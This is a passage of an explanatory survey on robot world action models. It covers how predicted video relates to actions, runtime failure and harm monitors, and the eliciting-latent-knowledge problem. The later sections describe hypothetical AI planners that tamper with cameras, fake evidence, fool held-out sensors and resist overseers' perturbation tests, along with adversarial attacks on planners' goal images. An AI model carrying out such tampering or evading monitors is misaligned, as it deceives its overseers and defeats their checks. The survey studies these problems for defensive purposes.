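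The two designs differ in their computation but can have exactly the same distribution of actions, so a record of what the robot did isn't enough to tell them apart. An agent can even generate a video and then ignore it, which happens if p(a | o, l, v) is the same for every v.

VERA, the system in *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), can't ignore its video. A video model with 14 billion parameters and no output for actions generates a short clip of the robot doing the task. A standard program then measures the motion m of each pixel from one frame to the next. A second network estimates J, which describes how far each pixel moves when the robot's joints move slightly. (This J, called a Jacobian, has nothing to do with the planner's score.) The system then finds the small action δa that best reproduces the motion in the clip:

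δa = argmin Σ_pixels ‖ J δa − m ‖² + λ ‖ δa ‖²,

where the last term discourages large movements.

If turning a joint by one degree moves the gripper 2 pixels, a 10-pixel shift in the clip produces a turn of about 5 degrees. Editing the clip so that the gripper moves only 6 pixels would reduce the turn to about 3 degrees. Making the cup blue in the clip would hardly matter if everything moved the same way. A viewer can therefore treat the motion in the clip as the plan the robot will try to carry out.

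The robot may still fail to follow the imagined video, because the translation into actions can go wrong. On a simulated arm, VERA's method succeeded 94 percent of the time, while a network that guessed the actions directly from pairs of frames never succeeded. The robot also carries out only the first part of each clip before it takes new images and generates another, so the last frames, where the cup stands safely on the tray, may never lead to a movement.

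Other video-first policies give the action network the latents or internal activations of the generated future instead of its pixels. Deleting the picture therefore has no effect on the action, but altering the latents can change it.

### Generating video and actions together

A joint world action model starts with noise for both the future video and the actions, and removes it from both in the same series of steps. Whether the video influences the actions, or the reverse, depends on which set of tokens can take in information from the other. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six arrangements. In some, the action tokens take in information from the video tokens, but in one, information flows only from the actions to the video, so the video has no influence on the actions it shows. A viewer can't tell from the clip which arrangement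 produced it.

A match between a policy's video and its actions doesn't show that the video determined the actions either. For *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on a family of NVIDIA world models, researchers ran a policy's predicted actions in a simulator and compared the result with the video the policy had predicted alongside them. For the camera on the robot's wrist, the agreement was 17.33 decibels on a standard scale, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 14 percent of the brightness range. The report calls this consistency strong, but a policy could do just as well on this test if its video merely followed from its actions.

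A joint model also need not compare its forecast with the goal. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a failed run in which a policy correctly predicted that its blocks would end up in the wrong order, and put them in that order anyway. A mismatch between forecast and outcome can warn of a failure, but an accurate forecast like this one gives no such warning.

### Safe video, unsafe action

The forecast and the action can also contradict each other. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *CTRLWAM* that ordinary training encourages this. The training program takes a recorded drive, such as one in which the car goes straight, and adds noise separately to the actions and the video. The noisy steering commands describe a different drive, perhaps one in which the car drifts left. The noisy video is a grainy version of the original footage, and when there is little noise, it still clearly shows the car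 going straight. The model therefore trains on drifting actions paired with straight-ahead video, and never on video of where the drift would lead.

When such a model generates a new future, the layout of the video tends to settle early, while the actions are still changing. The researchers illustrate the danger with a diagram of a hypothetical case in which the video shows the car passing an obstacle safely but the predicted path hits it.

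Their system, CtrlWAM, executes the noisy actions in a simulator, renders what the camera would see, and adds noise to that video instead. The recorded drive remains the target, so the model learns to correct both together. It also keeps the video noisier than the actions for longer, so that its layout can still change. If σ_a and σ_v are the noise levels of the actions and the video, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), then

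σ_v = ς σ_a / (1 + (ς − 1) σ_a).

With ς = 5, the video is still 83 percent noise when the actions are down to 50 percent.

To measure the mismatch, the researchers used a separate network to estimate the car's path from the generated video, then compared it with the path in the generated actions over 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3-Nano had an average gap of 6.21 metres before any further training on this driving data. Ordinary further training reduced the gap to 0.538 metres, and the full version of CtrlWAM reduced it to 0.513, an improvement of only about 5 percent over ordinary training. Some of the remaining gap may come from errors in the network's estimate of the path.

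A smaller experiment gives mixed support to the proposed cause. Replacing the recorded video with rendered video, without changing the noise schedule, increased the gap from 0.845 to 0.916 metres. The gap fell, to 0.798 metres, only when the noise schedule was changed too. An average gap of half a metre is enough to matter when a car passes a cyclist, so a viewer who sees a comfortable margin in the forecast should check it against the predicted path.

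### Predicting video only during training

Yuan and colleagues asked whether a robot that has learned to predict future video still needs to generate that video when it acts. Their model, Fast-WAM, learns to predict both video and actions, but its action tokens never have access to the future video tokens. When the robot runs, the program drops the future tokens and passes the current image through the video network once. The action network then uses the resulting features.

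The researchers trained three other versions for comparison and tested all four on more than 50 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator.

| Version | Learned to predict video | Generates a future when it runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% |
| Joint | Yes | Yes, together with the actions | 90.6% |
| Video first | Yes | Yes, before the actions | 91.3% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% |

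Generating a future made little difference, but leaving out the video training lowered performance by 8 percentage points. Fast-WAM chooses its actions in 190 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the time that existing models that generate futures take.

An engineer could still run Fast-WAM's video branch to produce a clip for a viewer, but the action tokens would have no access to it. The clip would show what the video branch predicts for such a scene, and the robot would act the same way without it.

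### Unfamiliar scenes

RoboTwin's test scenes resemble its training scenes. Later studies found that generating some representation of the future matters more when they don't.

*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used Fast-WAM's architecture to compare policies with and without access to the future. On familiar tasks, success rates were 97.8 percent with access and 96.9 percent without. Under changes such as a different camera position, lighting or layout, the rates fell to 67.7 percent with access and 53.8 percent without.

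In another test, the researchers left some tasks out of the action training but trained the video branch on footage of them. The policy with access to the predicted future succeeded on 69.9 percent of these tasks, and the policy without it succeeded on 5.9 percent. This is good evidence that predictions can guide actions, because the policy had no examples of the right actions to learn from.

The policy didn't need the predictions to become a picture, though. Generating a clean future took ten passes through the video network. When the researchers stopped after the first pass, the policy already did 8 to 90 points better than the one without access, depending on the test, and the other nine passes added at most 1.8 points. The first pass works on future tokens that are still pure noise, so a viewer who decoded them would see only static. The network's internal activations nevertheless contained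 nearly everything the policy could use.

*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap with policies trained on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings. On new tasks in simulation, a policy like Fast-WAM succeeded 9.2 percent of the time, and a video-first policy succeeded 96.7 percent of the time. On real robots, the rates were 13.3 and 80.0 percent. The exact real-robot rates are uncertain because there were only three tasks with 20 trials each, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

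They then built a policy that gets most of this benefit without generating a video. During training, they work backwards from each recorded future to the starting noise that would have produced it, and the action network learns from the activations of a single pass that starts from that noise. When the robot runs, the policy draws new noise and makes one pass. In simulation, it came close to the video-first policy's success rate, with about a sixth of the delay.

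An overseer could in principle save the noise and finish generating the video later, to see which future it corresponds to. But the action network used the activations, not the finished video, which might contain details that were not in them. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) raises the related concern that it may be unclear whether a policy using such activations relies on real information about the future or only on features that happen to correlate with the task.

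### Altering the future inside a working policy

Comparing separately trained policies can show that a policy doesn't need something, but not whether a particular policy uses it. Tang and colleagues tested this more directly by altering the predicted future while a policy was generating its actions, leaving the current image unchanged. They used two kinds of policy whose action tokens have access to the future video.

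In one test, the researchers corrupted the content of the future latents by mixing in noise, up to a strength of 0.5, while preserving the average and spread of the values. The policies predict the future in two time slots, and in the other test the researchers swapped these slots during part or all of the denoising.

| Strongest alteration | Familiar tasks | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Content corrupted: change in actions | Under 1% | Under 1% |
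| Order reversed: change in actions | 2.3 to 2.4% | 12.8 to 14.4% |
| Order reversed: loss of success | 6 to 11% | 24 to 32% |

Corrupting the content of the predicted future had no substantial effect on success. So the predicted future influences the action in these policies, mainly through the order of events.

The order of the predicted frames can matter much more than their detail. If the predicted gripper is at position 10 in the first slot and 14 in the second, the arm should move right. Swapping the slots gives 14 and then 10, so the arm should move left. Noise makes both positions less certain, but the gripper and the cup cover many latent cells, which together can still reveal the direction of the shift. The policies also train on future latents with all amounts of noise, so they have had a lot of training in ignoring it.

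Fast-WAM did just as well without a future, but this is consistent with the intervention study. Fast-WAM never had access to the future during training, so it had to learn to act from the current image. The policies in the intervention study did have access and came to depend on it, so a wrong future could mislead them.

Whether a predicted future helps a policy also depends on the conditions. Tang and colleagues trained separate policies with and without access to a predicted future. Those with access did 15 to 16 percent better than matching policies without it under shifted conditions, but 2 to 4 percent worse on familiar tasks. A policy can therefore depend on its forecast even on tasks where a policy trained without one would do slightly better.

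The interventions have several limits. The researchers altered latents, and the size of a change in latents may not match how visible it is in the decoded frames. There were only two future slots, so reversing their order was a single swap, which is weak evidence about longer forecasts. A reversed future is also unlike anything in training, and this may have caused some of the failures. Checking whether the arm moved in the reversed direction would help show whether it was following the imagined future or failing because the input was unfamiliar.

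Adding noise is also a weak test of whether the video's content matters, because it blurs the predicted future without replacing it with a different one. A stronger test would substitute a clean prediction of another outcome, such as the cup going to the left tray instead of the right one, and check whether the arm moves to the left tray. Even if the average change is under 1 percent, the content could still decide the action in a few cases, and these might be the important ones for a safety reviewer.

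The researchers ran all the interventions in simulation, with models of moderate size. They used real DROID recordings only to compare how well separately trained policies predicted the recorded actions. The policy with access to the future got 53.8 percent of the action values nearly right, and the one without it got 51.8 percent.

### What a viewer can infer from each design

| Design | Does the footage affect the action? | What a viewer can infer |
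|---|---|---|
| Acting on latents (Dreamer) | No | What the agent's practice looked like, if the footage comes from training |
| Scoring predicted outcomes | Yes, if the scoring program receives the frames | Why one option beat the others, if she has all the clips and scores |
| Video first | Yes, if the system computes actions from the frames | Which movement the robot will attempt next |
| Video and actions together | The decoded frames don't, but the latents behind them can | Which outcome the model predicts alongside its action, but not that it acted because of it |
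| Video only in training (Fast-WAM) | No | Nothing about the reason for a particular action |

Even in a video-first design, a viewer can't tell from the clip why the video model drew the cup's path around the laptop. Editing the laptop out of the starting image can show whether the laptop matters, but not whether its influence passes through the forecast. If the policy accepts the forecast as a separate input, a researcher can test this by giving it the image without the laptop and the forecast generated with the laptop present. If the arm still curves, the forecast is enough to produce the detour. If the arm goes straight, the policy is responding to the current image, and the forecast would have been a poor guide to why the arm moved as it did. The researcher would need to repeat the test with many noise draws and also try the image with the laptop and the forecast generated without it,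 because the arm may respond to both inputs.

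## Comparing predicted video with reality while a robot acts

A robot's predicted video can help catch mistakes whether or not it influenced the action, because it can be compared with what the camera records a moment later. If the prediction shows a cup in the gripper and the camera shows an empty gripper, something has gone wrong.

Many policies send the robot a *chunk* of actions, often about a second's worth, and take in no new camera images until the chunk ends. To check a chunk while it runs, a program stores each predicted frame with the time it represents. At that time, the program compares the frame with a new camera image, then lets the remaining actions run, requests a new plan or stops the robot. This check assumes that the camera image is accurate.

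The prediction also has to take the robot's actions into account. As Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foresight*, an object resting on the table is normal before a grasp but means failure after a lift. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in simulated household tasks, using image features instead of pictures. Their check caught 77.9 percent of failures in time, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent of successful runs. A version that used only the observations caught 48.6 percent. The threshold limits only unnecessary first interventions in runs like those used to set it, not the number of failures the check misses.

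### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared pixel error),

in decibels, so a higher number means a closer match. A typical error of 10 percent of the brightness range gives 20 decibels, and an error of 1 percent gives 40.

PSNR treats all pixels alike, so it is a poor alarm. Suppose a cup that covers 1 percent of the picture slips out of the gripper, and the pixels there are off by half the brightness range. The PSNR is 26 decibels. If the cup is where it should be but a cloud darkens the whole picture by 10 percent of the range, the PSNR is 20 decibels, so the harmless change gets the worse score.

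*LPIPS*, a measure of perceptual difference, runs both images through a neural network trained on images and compares the network's internal features. A score of 0 means no difference. LPIPS matches human judgments of similarity more closely, but it doesn't take the task into account either, and a small visual difference can matter a great deal if it appears in the space between the gripper's fingers.

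A *learned verifier* is a network trained to recognize which differences lead to failure. In *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, Qin, Tan and Wang (2026) compared one with simpler measures on LIBERO, the physics simulator used to test PrimeSim. They set each method's threshold to raise an alarm in 5 percent of successful runs. PSNR flagged 67.6 percent of failures and their verifier 97.1 percent (judging from the percentages, 23 and 33 of 34). An alarm counted no matter when in the run it came, so some may have come too late to help.

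Recovering from a failure was much harder than detecting it. After an alarm, the system gives a vision-language model the stored frame and the current image, and the model writes a short correction such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". These corrections raised the policy's success rate only from 97.85 to 98.10 percent, or ten more successes in 4,000 runs. Replanning without a correction helped even less. The researchers explain that these policies learn from successful demonstrations, so their plans are unreliable once something has gone wrong.

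### Correct predictions of bad outcomes

*GreenWAM* used PSNR and LPIPS to study how prediction errors relate to failures. It tested its policy on 50 RoboTwin tasks, in scenes like those in the task demonstrations and in randomized scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights. After each chunk of about a second, it compared the predicted frames with those from the simulated head camera. The baseline forecast repeats the last camera image, which is hard to beat when little moves.

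In successful runs in familiar scenes, the predictions beat this baseline by a median of 9.6 decibels, so their squared error was about a ninth as large. But the researchers also reviewed 20 random failures in familiar scenes, and in 19 of them the policy had correctly predicted what would happen, including the bad result. In one, it never let go of a block, and in another, it dropped an object beside its target. In the run described earlier, it stacked the blocks in the wrong order.

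A person who knew the right order could have spotted that last mistake in the forecast before the robot made it, even though a measure of prediction error would not have detected it.

In randomized scenes, the predicted frames diverged from the real ones much more often, and the error became a useful warning of failure. The success rate was 85 percent in the runs with the smallest average LPIPS and 27 percent in the third of runs with the largest. Runs with accurate predictions still succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones when the researchers measured the error over just the first 100 steps, so the difference isn't only because failed runs end in strange scenes.

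Even here, an alarm based on prediction error would miss many failures. The policy succeeds in about 48 percent of randomized runs. Out of 100 such runs, flagging the third with the largest error would catch about 24 of the 52 failures and wrongly flag about 9 of the 48 successes. In some of the failures the researchers reviewed, the policy predicted that it would grasp the wrong object and then did, so the predicted frames could have matched the real ones well.

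These results seem to conflict with those of Qin and colleagues, whose verifier caught nearly every failure. One possible reason is that their verifier was trained on the outcomes of whole runs, so it may detect a failing scene even when the forecast matches it. The policies and tasks also differed.

### When to continue and when to replan

A robot that makes a new plan after every few actions can correct mistakes quickly, but it spends much of its time planning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, use a learned verifier to decide how much of each plan to carry out. Their policy predicts up to 64 actions together with latents of the future video. During execution, the verifier computes a confidence score

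e = μ(current image, predicted video, remaining actions, instruction),

where e lies between 0 and 1. The robot continues if e is at least 0.5 and makes a new plan otherwise. The predicted video includes latents for the moments just before and just after the current one.

The researchers trained the verifier on successful and failed runs, and on good plans they had corrupted, for example by swapping actions or reversing the gripper's commands. The verifier reuses the policy's stored latents and encodes only the newest camera image, so a check takes 0.015 seconds.

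| Execution | Success in randomized simulation | Plans per simulated run | Success on a real robot | Time per real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 actions | 85.7% | 5.5 | 65.8% | 84 s |
| Always 64 actions | 87.4% | 1.7 | 61.7% | 39 s |
| Up to 64 actions, with the verifier | 88.2% | 1.7 | 75.0% | 41 s |

Most of the time saved comes from the longer plans, since always carrying out 64 actions is slightly faster still. In simulation, the verifier added less than a percentage point to the success rate of those long plans. On the real robot it added 13 points, perhaps because real motors and contacts are less predictable. The exact gain is uncertain because each of the six tasks apparently had only about 20 trials.

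Wang and colleagues tested simpler checks that used the similarity of pixels or latents to decide when to replan. Success in randomized simulation was about 85 percent with either check, lower than with no check. The pixel check also took 1.16 seconds because the program had to decode the predicted frames first.

A decision to continue doesn't mean that the robot is safe. The researchers compared the verifier's decisions on the five hardest tasks with matching runs in which the robot always carried out 64 actions. Those runs failed 77.8 percent of the time where the verifier had called for a new plan, and 31.6 percent of the time where it had decided to continue. Because the verifier learned to predict whether a plan would work, it could also give a high score to a plan that completes the task but knocks over a glass.

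### Predicting harm before the robot moves

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks for harm before the robot begins each chunk of commands. The policy proposes a chunk of 16 commands, which covers about a second. Its video branch predicts the outcome of exactly those commands, using two denoising steps and small frames to save time. A separate network called Safe-Guard receives the predicted frames, the current camera views, the robot's state and the commands. It gives a risk score to each command and to the whole chunk, and the check uses the highest of these scores.

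If that score reaches a threshold, the robot discards the chunk and makes a short, slow retreat before the policy proposes another one. In simulation, the robot stops after three rejections in a row.

Safe-Guard learned from about 25,000 short examples, labelled by what happened when a robot carried out the commands. The hazards include collisions, dropped objects and a knife moving towards a person's hand. Failing the task doesn't count as a hazard by itself. On 1,352 new examples, Safe-Guard detected 92.5 percent of the hazards and wrongly flagged 8.1 percent of the safe examples.

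In 400 simulated trials on tasks from its training, Safe-Guard reduced the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0 to 10.8 percent. On four new tasks, the reduction was smaller, from 29.8 to 17.3 percent. The researchers also adapted Safe-Guard with 258 real examples and tested it on a real robot arm with staged hazards. Hazardous events fell from 43 to 6 in 60 runs, and Safe-Guard raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles. Across five ordinary tasks, the real arm succeeded in 148 of 200 trials with Safe-Guard and 151 of 200 without it.

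Without the predicted frames, 13 of the 60 staged runs had a hazardous event instead of 6. The frames helped most with falling objects, since a collision is often apparent from the commanded position alone. But Safe-Guard depends even more on the commands. Replacing the predicted frames with those from another example lowered its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe chunks passed) by 10.9 percentage points, while replacing the commands in the same way lowered it by 36.8 points. A person who saw only the predicted frames would therefore miss much of the reason for a retreat.

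False stops are difficult to count on a real robot, because once it has retreated, nobody knows whether the rejected action would have worked. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) measured them by making the robot pause for five seconds after an alarm, letting it carry on, and recording the outcome. Its monitor predicts latents, without any watchable frames, and decides half a second before the gripper closes. Across four grasping tasks, the monitor caught 76 to 100 percent of failed grasps, but it would have stopped up to 25 percent of the good ones.

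### Four combinations of prediction and outcome

A prediction can be right or wrong, and the outcome can be good or bad. The methods differ in which combinations they handle well.

| Prediction and outcome | Example | Pixel or LPIPS comparison | Learned verifier | WAtcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good | The cup lands on the tray as predicted | No alarm | Usually no alarm | Usually no alarm |
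| Right, bad | The robot drops the cup, as predicted | Misses it | May catch it if it has learned from similar failures | Can catch it before the robot acts |
| Wrong, good | The cup takes another path but arrives safely | False alarm if the difference is large | Usually ignores it | False stop if the prediction shows a fall |
| Wrong, bad | The cup slips although the prediction shows a firm grip | Catches it if the difference is large enough | Usually catches it once the slip is visible | May miss it, unless the commands or the current view reveal the risk |

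A robot could use WAtcher to prevent harm that the model predicts correctly, and the comparison methods to detect harm that the model failed to predict, though only after that harm has begun. Using both would cause more false alarms.

Neither is designed to catch a harmless-looking mistake that the policy predicts correctly, such as putting the blocks in the wrong order. The forecast matches reality, and nothing falls or collides. To catch the mistake, a person or program has to compare the forecast with the instruction, as a planner's judge does when it scores candidate videos.

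### Whether a person can act in time

These programs are fast enough to run between a robot's movements. Safe-Guard's check takes 32 milliseconds and ContactGuard's takes 22. Changing the plan can take longer, and Liu and colleagues note that the robot keeps carrying out old actions in the meantime. Without optimizations, GreenWAM needs 436 milliseconds to make a plan, and an arm moving at 20 centimetres a second travels about 9 centimetres in that time. GreenWAM's fastest version needs 35 milliseconds, in which the arm travels less than 1 centimetre.

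A person is much slower. GreenWAM's forecast covers 1.07 seconds and takes that long to watch at normal speed, so someone watching it while the robot moves gets no advance warning. Showing the last frame first would give the viewer most of a second of warning. But people need about a quarter of a second to react even to a simple signal they expect, and longer to notice that two blocks are in the wrong order. The arm then needs time to stop.

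She can intervene reliably only if the robot waits for her. Suppose a task takes 40 chunks of one second each. A five-second pause before every chunk would add more than three minutes. The robot could instead pause only when Safe-Guard raises an alarm. In simulation, Safe-Guard wrongly rejected 5.3 percent of safe chunks, and at that rate there would be about two unnecessary pauses per task. That is manageable, but she would see only the forecasts that Safe-Guard flagged, which would not include the wrongly stacked blocks. If the robot can hold still safely while she looks, a developer could add pauses before steps that are hard to undo, such as letting go of a glass.

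## Predicted camera footage when the cameras can be tampered with

The checks in the previous section compare predicted frames with what a camera records, so they work only if the camera shows what is there. If a robot arm spills coffee on the tray and then stops with its forearm over the puddle, an overhead camera records what looks like a clean tray. A good video world model would have predicted that footage, so the comparison would not reveal the spill.

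The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, uses this kind of *sensor tampering* as its main example of a wider problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report information about events that its cameras don't show, when that information is inside the model and contributes to its predictions. They call this information latent knowledge. "Latent" here means hidden from the people asking, and is unrelated to the compressed frames that earlier sections call latents.

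### The vault

In their example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond from robbers. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner, much like WorldLine's, then searches for the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

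A plan's score depends only on its predicted footage, not on the diamond itself. Some plans stop the robber, while others let him take the diamond and leave a fake, or make the camera show an old picture. Plans whose footage looks the same get the same score. Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to find the trick by reading the list of actions.

In the vault, the model correctly predicts what the camera will record. A better model makes the problem worse, because it predicts more accurately which kinds of tampering will produce good footage. It would fix the physics errors described earlier, such as a generated cup floating beside the gripper, because in those cases the model is wrong about what the camera will record.

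It also differs from an attack on the model's input. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) changed each pixel of a planner's goal image by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255. In one example, the planner then pushed a block to a place the attacker had chosen, although random noise twice as strong did no harm. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) points out that an attacker who can manipulate a world model can mislead planning, training and evaluation at once. These attacks make the model misread an image, so immunity to them would not help the owner of the vault, whose model reads everything correctly.

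### How a search finds tampering

A planner may usually pick a tampering plan even if such plans are very rare. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and 200 of them reach the top score. In 50 of these the diamond is safe, and in the other 150 it only looks safe because the plan tampers with the camera. The rest don't involve tampering but score lower. A planner that picks at random among the top scorers chooses a tampering plan 75 percent of the time, although such plans make up 0.015 percent of the total.

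An inspector who checked 1,000 plans at random would have only a 14 percent chance of finding any that involve tampering. She could reasonably report that tampering is very rare, even though the next plan the system carried out would probably involve it.

The planner is more likely to choose a tampering plan when it searches more plans. If it considers only 32 random plans out of the million, it will choose a tampering plan about once in 200 attempts, because it rarely finds a top-scoring plan of either kind. The chance rises to 14 percent with 1,000 plans and 65 percent with 10,000. A laboratory that tested the system with a small search would therefore see few signs of the problem that a larger search would cause.

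The 50 and 150 are invented, and the real ratio depends on the task. If keeping a cup upright is easy, thousands of honest plans may reach the top score and outnumber the tampering ones. If the task is nearly impossible, as it might be against a very skilled robber, the only plans with perfect footage may be the ones that fake it.

### Two ways to answer a question about the diamond

The owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. They worry that training could produce either of two kinds of reporter.

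The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The predictor might, for instance, keep track of what is at every point in space. The translator would search those points for the diamond and answer "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The *human simulator* instead works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. In symbols,

direct translator: answer = T(h, q)
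human simulator: answer = H(v, a, v̂, q),

where h is the predictor's internal state, q is the question, v is the footage so far, a is the list of actions and v̂ is the predicted footage.

Three cases show why ordinary training may not separate them. The question is always "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | A viewer's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
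|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and the camera shows a fake | A diamond | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

If people label only the cases they are sure about, the training data contain only the first two rows. Both reporters answer every question there correctly, so they have the same loss. Adding viewers' labels for the third row would be worse, because it would give the human simulator the lower loss. If three of 10,000 labelled clips show a theft that the viewers missed, the human simulator matches every label, and the direct translator is marked wrong for correctly reporting the three thefts.

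The owner could get correct labels for the third row from someone who knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the clips. An ordinary human simulator would fail on these clips, but a reporter could still pass by simulating a more careful viewer. If people know of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, this viewer checks for all hundred. The reporter would then miss only tampering that no person understands, such as an attack based on unfamiliar physics.

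For a robot arm in a laboratory, that would be a good result, because people understand nearly all the tampering such an arm could do, like blocking a lens or turning a camera away. The Alignment Research Center sets a higher standard because it wants methods that still work for systems far more capable than people. It rejects a method as soon as anyone can describe a possible case in which the method fails, without estimating how likely that case is.

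In 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, awarded $274,000, and sorted the proposals by the counterexamples that applied to them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains why better labels alone haven't solved the problem. It describes the problem with causal diagrams and proves two theorems about an agent that always gives the answers its training rewards most. If the people or programs grading its answers make mistakes it can learn to predict, the agent will become a simulator of the graders. If the graders make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, it may still become one.

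The second theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee for training methods that judge an agent only by its behaviour, but it doesn't estimate how often such training would go wrong, and it doesn't cover methods that choose between reporters by examining their internal workings. The proof also assumes that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which Friedl and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for advanced systems.

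### More cameras, and a sensor that the model doesn't predict

More sensors are the obvious remedy, but they may expose only some of the tampering. If 140 of the 150 tampering plans interfere with one camera and the other ten replace the diamond with a good fake, a second camera that people also watch could expose all 140. That would reduce the share of tampering among the top plans from 75 percent to 17 percent (10 of 60). A third and fourth camera would not expose the other ten, because a good fake looks right from every side. A scale under the pedestal might, but not if the fake weighs the same as the diamond.

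Christiano and colleagues agree that installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. The approach may fail against a system that makes very sophisticated plans, and they consider it unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. People also have to understand what the sensors record. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends camera images and lidar points to its operator. If she can't interpret the points, she can't use them to check an object that the camera images misrepresent.

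Extra sensors can also help separate a faulty reading from a real change. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) makes this distinction using a diagram of which quantities affect which others. For example, a kettle's heater warms the water, and hot water produces steam. If the heater is on and the thermometer reads 20 degrees, either the heater has failed or the thermometer is wrong. A normal amount of steam suggests that the thermometer is wrong, while no steam suggests that the heater has failed. This works only if the steam reading is accurate, so a plan that falsified both readings consistently would defeat it.

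Another proposal is a *held-out sensor*, which the model never has to predict. People check its readings before they label the training clips, so they catch some tampering that the ordinary cameras miss. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how this could fail. The reporter might infer that the sensor exists from signs in the room or people's past behaviour, predict its reading too, and give the answer a person would give after seeing both the footage and that reading. Predicting the extra sensor might not be much harder than predicting the ordinary cameras.

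A held-out sensor may be more useful purely as an alarm. If its readings never affect the planner's score or anyone's labels, the planner gains nothing by fooling it, and a plan that makes the ordinary cameras show a diamond will often leave a held-out camera showing an empty pedestal. A plan can still fool the held-out camera by accident, because a fake diamond made for the ordinary cameras will fool it too. A different kind of held-out sensor, such as a scale, is therefore a better choice.

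The alarm also becomes less useful each time developers respond to it. Imagine that 20 percent of the systems they might build protect the diamond, 60 percent fool only the known cameras, and 20 percent fool the hidden sensor too. Half of the systems that pass would then protect the diamond, which is much better than 20 percent but still not safe. If the developers keep adjusting a failed system until the alarm stops, the odds may be worse, because they could be teaching a system that fools the known cameras to fool the hidden sensor as well.

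A model could also learn to predict the reading of any sensor from a description of it, so that people could ask what a camera behind the pedestal would show. But during training, every description is of a real sensor. The Alignment Research Center doubts that the model's answers would be very meaningful when the model can tell that a sensor doesn't exist. And if the system looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds, the correct prediction for an imaginary camera may be a tampered image.

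### Experiments that could expose tampering

People could also investigate afterwards, and one proposal is to have a second AI system design an experiment to show that the sensors are wrong, such as building an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room. This fails if the first system has also tampered with the instruments that record the result. The Alignment Research Center imagines an extreme case in which tiny machines fill the room and fake the outcome of almost any test, so that an egg broken on the floor would make the right sound and leave a yolk.

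An AI system that gets credit for exposing tampering could also create convincing false evidence of it, by proposing an experiment that itself tampers with a previously untouched vault. One could try to recognize faked evidence by the number of steps needed to produce it, on the theory that revealing real tampering should take fewer steps than faking it.

A numerical example shows why this might not work. Suppose it takes N steps to undo 10N + 100 steps of tampering. After a simple attempt of 200 steps, revealing the truth takes 10 steps, far fewer than the 200 needed for a new attempt. After 3,100 steps of tampering, revealing the truth takes 300 steps, which is more than the 200 needed for a simple attempt. The vault with the most tampering would then look as trustworthy as one that had not been tampered with.

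It might be easier to look for small changes to a plan that make hidden tampering visible. If a plan puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, a slightly different plan might put it there upside down, and anyone watching would notice. An overseer can easily run this test in a video world model by altering the actions and generating the footage again. But some plans may stop working when any step changes. In the Alignment Research Center's most extreme example, the system first installs a device that cuts its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. No altered version of the plan then leads to tampering, so the overseer sees nothing odd in the footage from those versions.

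The organization says only that these failures are possible. Most of them would require abilities that no current robot has, such as building an army of tiny machines. The robot arm whose forearm covers the puddle is much easier to deal with, because a person can lift the arm and look.

### Whether the footage looks normal for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, describes an approach without a reporter, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. In a set of trusted clips, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If researchers could explain how the model's computation leads to that image in the trusted clips, they could check whether the same explanation holds for a new clip.

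Normally the diamond looks the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off the same object. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but only because he copied the diamond's appearance. A model that predicts the picture by working out what the robber does would have to compute it differently than in the normal case, and the method looks for that difference.

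A detector of this kind ignores whether the input is unusual. A clip with a new guard and a new carpet can look strange and still show the diamond for the normal reason. In practice, unusual inputs are hard to separate from unusual reasons, and a plan that protects the diamond in an original way, perhaps by moving it to a safer pedestal, may set off a false alarm.

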